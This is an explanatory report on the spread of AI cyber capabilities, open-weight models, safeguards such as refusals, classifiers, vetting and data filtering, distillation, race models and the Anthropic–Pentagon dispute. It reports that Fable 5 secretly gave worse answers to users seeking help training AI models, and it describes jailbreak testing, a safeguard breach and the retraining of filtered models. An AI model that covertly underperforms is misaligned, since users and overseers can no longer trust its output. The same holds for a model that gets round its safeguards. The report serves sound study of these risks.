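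In other measurements, the lag is at the longer end of AISI's range or beyond it. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

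A few months is a large gap when models improve this quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leading model can complete tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, repeated the comparison on three new networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten runs are too few to show which is better. *Open-Weight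 Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful Kimi run at about $42.

Kimi refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had tried to reduce the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, but two other AI models had done so by 1 December (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

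### How long the head start lasted

The first open-weight model to rival Mythos Preview was probably GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks. During that time, only selected partners and verified users could use its most sensitive functions (KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). The delay gave defenders a head start too, but only about as long as maintainers take on average to patch one serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds.

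Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined the model after its release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that users could easily get round GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in presenting the model as dangerous. Z.ai's own figures support part of the comparison. They show GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 on a test of detecting flaws, but scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on a test of exploiting them (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

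| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 22 May | Maintainers have patched 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them | 6 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations and predicts that many companies will have similar models in 6 to 12 months | 8 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 18 |
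| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | about 20 |
| 29 September | Anthropic's researchers write that comparable models have arrived | 25 |
| 8 October | Anthropic admits that cyber risk has not fallen enough | 26 |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 or more |

By this estimate, the head start lasted about 20 weeks. It may have been shorter against a government that could steal a model or build its own.

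Commey's condition, that defenders must finish before an adversary obtains the capability, applies to each flaw separately. Defenders have to find the flaw, check and report it, write a patch, and get users to install it:

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{patch}} + t_{\text{install}} < 20 \text{ weeks}.$$

Suppose a partner finds a flaw four weeks after the launch, checking and reporting it take four more, and writing the patch takes two, the average. The magazine that published Poireault's article reported in October that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months, or 13 weeks, to patch. If installation takes that long, the total is $4 + 4 + 2 + 13 = 23$ weeks, three weeks too long. If users' computers installed the update automatically within a week, the total would be 11 weeks, and defenders would finish with nine to spare.

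The example also assumes that there is no backlog of flaws. About six and a half weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws, or at most 82 a week if it sent them all in that time. At that pace, reporting the expected 3,900 would have taken about 47 weeks, and more than half would still have been unreported when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Anthropic could report flaws faster, but maintainers were already struggling to handle the reports they had.

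Publishing a patch creates another deadline, because attackers can see from the corrected code where the mistake was. Security researchers call the time before the patch reaches users the "patch gap". *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. Using only public information available when each version came out, the model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

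These were experiments, and the preparation cost more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about as much and failed. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw that the model had found, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until release and to release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue weekly updates, but the model needed only two days.

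Glasswing was meant to produce many patches before attackers had such a model. After late August, each new patch for open-source software could also help an attacker who had GLM-5.3, at least until users installed the patch.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers took AI tools that security professionals use to test defences and combined them with cheap open models, or with closed models from illegal resellers.

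The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the tools exploited were new. It thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities but made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The tools were also easy to detect, though later ones might not be. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model caused it. Other open models were available, and some attackers were using closed ones, including some of the best.

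The attacks also show a limit to what Glasswing could achieve. It looked mainly for unknown flaws, but these attackers used known weaknesses that organisations hadn't fixed. An organisation that hasn't installed last year's patches gains little from the discovery of another 129,000 flaws, and it will have even more patches to install.

There is less evidence that attackers are using the flaws Glasswing found. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, according to The Hacker News. Defenders may have patched the rest in time, or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

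### Would an open release in April have been survivable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos as an open-weight model in April. Lambert expected more security incidents, but thought they would have sped up an existing trend. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level of ability and anyone could download it, yet more than a month later little seemed to have changed.

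Lambert was responding to strong warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model, and Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Lambert thought people who expected open models to cripple computer systems had made a testable prediction that was likely to be wrong.

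A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it worked, at considerable expense, and gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting disaster. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

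Events after August are imperfect evidence of what a public release of Mythos in April would have done, because Glasswing's partners had been repairing their software for 20 weeks by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If Mythos had been public from the start, attackers could have looked for the 271 Firefox flaws at the same time as Mozilla. Lambert's original argument also relied on little more than a month of public evidence, and the NCSC described the rise in attacks only later.

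Garrity's figures help Lambert's case, though. If maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the open-source flaws, much of that software was nearly as exposed in August as in April. Yet the disaster that Wiblin feared has not happened. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The evidence so far suggests that an open release in April would have caused serious trouble, probably worse than the trouble in the autumn, but it gives little support to predictions of general collapse.

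Open models can also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that Anthropic never invited into Glasswing can run GLM-5.3 on its own computers to check its systems without sending anyone its data, though it may not have the staff to act on the results.

The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can change them, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, thinks AI will probably help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. On 1 December, after the two AI models completed AISI's hardest network, the NCSC urged organisations to install patches within hours.

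## Separating uses inside an AI model

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic kept a whole model from the public. Two months after the project began, the company thought its safeguards had improved enough to let everyone use a similar model while blocking the dangerous uses. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

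The underlying model has enough knowledge to be dangerous. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a later exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

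### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples and rewarding it for declining. This changes the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge, so a user may still get the dangerous answer by finding the right wording, a trick called a jailbreak.

Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker and less dangerous Claude model answers instead. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting*, this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic also looks through past use for suspicious patterns.

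Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how outsiders tested these defences before the launch. The company offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Another tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

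These are good results, but 1,000 hours is only about six months of full-time work for one person, and a hostile government could devote far more. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect an attacker before they do much harm.

A smaller breach led within days to US export controls on both new models, imposed on 12 June. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The breach therefore gave an attacker little that other models didn't already offer. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks partly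 by how much they add to existing tools.

### What the classifiers cost honest users

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, because this catches more of the harmful ones. It also trained a new classifier to stop the method the Amazon researchers had found. The new classifier blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

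At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even at that rate, nearly all the interruptions affect honest users when misuse is rare, as with false alarms in biological inspections.

Some of the early blocks were absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic soon fixed this, then narrowed the classifiers in several steps.

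| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 sends most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model | Classifiers of all kinds trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| August | A new biology classifier allows more health and educational questions | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, but not write exploits | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session for programmers |
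| November | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks |

If these reductions can be multiplied, cybersecurity blocks have fallen to about 16% of their original level and biology blocks to about 9%. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. Fewer blocks don't necessarily mean better classifiers, since part of the fall in September came from a decision to allow a previously forbidden kind of work. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before, but a count of blocks can't show whether more harmful requests now get through.

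The classifiers also block useful work when they function as intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of useful work that resembles harmful work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, which contains substances that make blood pressure crash. Fable therefore deliberately blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic does not count these blocks as errors, but a vaccine researcher still loses the model's help.

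That help could be valuable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes asking Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with a typical 10–15%. The safeguards can affect programmers too. On a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with weaker models doing the tasks that the classifiers blocked.

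Anthropic accepts these losses because it thinks a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Under the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, even a poorly targeted measure can be worthwhile if it prevents a large enough harm. Whether it is worthwhile here depends heavily on the probability of such a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

### Checking who is asking

A classifier that looks only at the question can't tell a vaccine developer from a weapons developer when both would ask the same thing. Anthropic therefore runs two programmes that give vetted users fewer restrictions, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A drug company can get help with biology while the model's cybersecurity safeguards stay on.

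The vetting has been slow. In August, Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models. By early September it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organisations, so a capable laboratory elsewhere could be excluded because of its location, whatever its work.

The June export controls showed how crude identity checks can be. The government's order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, but the public had to wait until 1 July, 19 days after the order.

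Vetting also does little to show who will use an account later. An approved employee may misuse it, or a thief may take it over. Some of that autumn's cyberattackers had bought access to closed models from illegal resellers.

Monitoring for misuse reduces customers' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. After customers complained, it developed a system in which they store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with no data retention, so Anthropic has for now given up some of the monitoring it had thought necessary.

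### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals, classifiers and vetting are meant to control a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological weapons and some without.

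One filter for an AI model's training data first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. Documents with at least two of the terms went to a classifier, which judged whether the text was about dangerous biology. This took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. It also removed a lot of harmless science, because a word such as "pathogen" appears in both medical textbooks and weapons research.

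The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their abilities outside biology did not noticeably suffer.

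The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant for 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles undid the main rival method but had no effect on the filtered models.

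This is strong evidence that a model's lack of knowledge lasts longer than a trained refusal. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do, because each attempt took only about 17 hours on two chips. The test also measured only factual knowledge, and making a weapon requires much more.

When the researchers gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered ones. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore find what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues note that the agent might not add much, since a person could do the same search, but an agent that can find, combine and explain scattered papers would still save a novice a great deal of work. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using text they were given, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

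They also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, which did not work better than filtering alone and sometimes improved the models' scores.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Biologists have tried a similar exclusion with a model of DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2 with open weights in February 2025. They trained it on genomes from across all of life but left out viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They found that the model was poor at predicting and generating the sequences of such viruses.

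Evo's developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in the model's training data. This preserved a benefit, because such viruses may help treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to design these viruses, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

The exclusion was only partly successful. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also pick out mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system, though not well, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment showed that some of the missing ability can return, but not that the model could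 design a dangerous virus. Virus genomes are easy to find because scientists publish them for vaccine and public-health research.

In both experiments, leaving data out made misuse harder but not impossible, so the results agree more than they seem to. It is still unclear how much extra training would fully restore the knowledge, especially in a much larger model that learns faster from fewer examples.

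### Once anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. When the developer publishes the weights, users can run and change their own copies.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model | Users can remove them with modest effort |
| Classifiers | Usually on the developer's computers | Users can leave them out |
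| Identity checks | In the developer's account system | They no longer control who uses a copy |
| Filtered training data | In what the model has learned | The gaps remain, but users may be able to fill some of them |

A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak in an open-weight model can do little about it. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi, but people can keep using the old one. Anthropic, by contrast, retrained a classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks and applied it to all users.

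### Copying a model through its answers

A closed model can also lose its safeguards without anyone stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model picks up some of the first model's skills. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that distillers use thousands of fake accounts and could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Fable has a classifier that looks for distillation attempts and passes them to a weaker model. In September, Anthropic also closed off a common way of extracting the model's reasoning. The company has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its product, but that doesn't make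 the safety concern false.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

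Both governments have a point. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The dispute about its importance is harder to settle because Chinese companies also have skilled researchers and publish their own methods, and outsiders can't see how much of a model's ability came from copied answers.

Distillation can undermine selective pursuit even if Fable never answers a dangerous question. A rival could train a new model on Fable's harmless answers to copy its general skill at programming and reasoning, then train that model to write exploits. Blocking dangerous answers gives less protection when a model can learn most of the skill from harmless ones.

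### The case for open weights

A law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to rely on an AI company's promises about how long it keeps clients' files or who may see them. Open weights are the simplest way to get privacy for an organisation with enough computers and staff, though Anthropic's new storage system offers another.

Researchers also learn things from open models that they can't learn from closed ones. Black and colleagues could retrain Evo 2 because anyone can download it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what changes when part of the training data is missing. Outsiders who test Fable can see its answers, but they depend on Anthropic for almost everything else.

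Independence may be the best argument for open models. In June, users around the world lost Fable because of one order from the American government, while people running open models kept theirs. At launch, Fable 5 had also secretly given worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced AI models. Lambert, the newsletter writer, called a model that does this "categorically misaligned". Anthropic gave way after a day and began telling users when it switched them to a weaker model. Nobody can secretly change a user's copy of an open model, though the user may not fully understand it.

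Critics of open weights object that these advantages go to everyone, including people who want to do harm, and that no one can withdraw the weights after release. Supporters reply that a new open model usually adds little to what people can already download. That is often true of a single release, but many small additions can amount to a large one. Open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking skill, so withholding a model's weights delays the spread of that skill only briefly.

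The balance of benefit and risk in publishing a model depends on what the model can do. Publishing one that is no more dangerous than existing open models adds little risk and brings real benefits. The case is much weaker for a model that would be the first to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, unless filtering has reliably removed that ability. Privacy and independence are valuable, but other methods can provide some of both.

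### Rare knowledge and ordinary skills

Filtering works best when a harm depends on facts that appear in few documents and that most users never need. Some details of how to produce a dangerous virus may fit this description. Filtering can remove them while leaving the model able to write letters, explain tax law and teach school biology.

Filtering dangerous facts out of training data works less well when useful research needs the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could keep those facts out of training and supply them to vetted scientists from a separate library, since the model can still use text it is given. With an open model, anyone who obtained the library could give the model the same text.

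Filtering can do very little when good and bad uses require the same skill. Finding software flaws is the clearest case. Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at writing exploits, but the model still matched Mythos 5. An AI that can write a convincing email for a bank can also write one for a fraudster pretending to be the bank.

General reasoning can also replace specialised training. Anthropic had not trained Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, but when tested on this task, the model outperformed programs built specifically to work with proteins. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus, and there was no obvious set of training documents whose removal would have kept the model from acquiring it. Classifiers and vetting can still restrict such skills in a closed model. An open model requires protections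 outside the model, such as screening DNA orders or repairing software before an attacker reaches it.

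## Competition, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over forbidden uses

A developer that keeps its model closed can refuse a harmful use, but it cannot make its competitors refuse. A rival may pull ahead by taking fewer precautions, which pressures the careful developer to cut its own. A rival may also sell to the customers the careful developer turned away. Researchers have modeled the pressure to cut precautions mathematically. The evidence about lost customers comes mostly from individual disputes, including the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

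### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which varies at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them.

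The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions make no difference, so everyone faces the risk the winner chose. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

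Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. A would like to be completely safe, but then B could win with any safety level below 0.7. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.7 to B, while a safe victory for A would be worth only 0.5 to it, so B would cut corners. A has to lower its own safety until B no longer gains by undercutting it:

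$$s_A = \frac{c_A - c_B}{e} = \frac{0.9 - 0.6}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

B could now win only with a safety level below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to B, so B stops there. A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster, although it started well ahead and neither team wanted a disaster.

If enmity rose to 1, A's safety would fall to 0.3 and the risk would rise to 70%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but B's capability rose to 0.8, the risk would be 80%. In this model, therefore, anything that narrows the leader's advantage, such as distillation, makes the race more dangerous.

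### Rivals, enmity and information

The overall risk is the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with $\mu = 1$.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
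| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, partly because the leader is then more likely to have a close rival.

The effect of information is more surprising. Suppose $n$ teams know nothing about anyone's capability and all choose the same safety level $s$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s \times e$ to it. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases lowering its safety only adds a risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when $s = \mu/(en)$. If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

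A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a leader that knows everyone's takes large risks if a rival is close. The danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but learning more beyond that doesn't always increase it. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

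Adding teams can also lower the risk of disaster. When $\mu$ is 5, skill matters much more than risk-taking. If each team then knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits, which would make losing less costly. The teams have good reason to want such a change. In the model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, the winner's average safety is one-third, so each team can expect a payoff of one-sixth,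 compared with one-half if both took full precautions.

### What the race model leaves out

In the model, the first team to finish takes everything, and any disaster ruins everyone equally. Teams choose once, cannot drop out or make binding promises, and face no regulator. Real companies have released many AI models, but no company has won outright, and they often repair a flawed product after selling it.

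Customers may also punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that may be found out and lose their market if they skip precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives a formula in which any number of teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If one of two teams doubles its speed by skipping precautions, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. A 25% chance of exposure cancels that gain, leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first.

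In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader made the related objection that a team needs some safety for its AI to work at all. That is true of faults the developer would notice in ordinary use, but less true of safeguards against misuse, since a model without them may work well for paying customers.

Competitors can also reach different outcomes depending on what they expect of each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* calculates what two companies would earn if each stuck to one policy. If both are safe, each earns 59 points. If only one is safe, it earns 5.4 points and its unsafe rival earns 121.6. If both are unsafe, each earns 68. However, an unsafe company may lose everything, whatever its rival does.

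If the chance of losing everything is 40%, an unsafe company can expect 73 points against a safe rival and 41 against an unsafe one. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both were safe. At a 70% chance, the figures fall to 36 and 20, and each company does best by copying the other. If both are safe, or both unsafe, neither would gain by switching alone. Safety is the better policy against any rival only when the chance is above about 92%.

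*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar middle range in a model where two firms continually adjust their speed. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may either race or hold back. Information has a different effect here than in the 2013 model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, plausibly because a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is still holding back.

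If expectations matter this much, talking about a race may help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University made this criticism of AI race rhetoric in 2018. In the terms of the 2013 model, hostile talk raises enmity, and exaggerating a rival's progress makes the leader think its advantage is smaller than it is. American politicians exaggerated Soviet progress in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, and it went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. But staying silent about a real race would not end it, and an alarming forecast can encourage cooperation, as Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have done.

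### How the Pentagon dispute began

When the dispute began, American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a person's approval.

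In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

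Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon said it did not want the forbidden uses either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). The two sides disagreed mainly about who should have the final say if the Pentagon later wanted those uses.

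### What rival suppliers agreed to

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard that month. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said its agreement allowed lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

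If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted some of the same limits from OpenAI in a different form. The form matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and Congress can change the law. Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply if the government later made the forbidden uses lawful.

### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. One of the laws concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and Lin found that the company did not fit that description. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

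The government weakened its case by conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and by continuing to deal with Anthropic after casting it as a potential saboteur. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in April.

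The other law, passed in 2018, is broader, and Congress assigned cases under it to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law's definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

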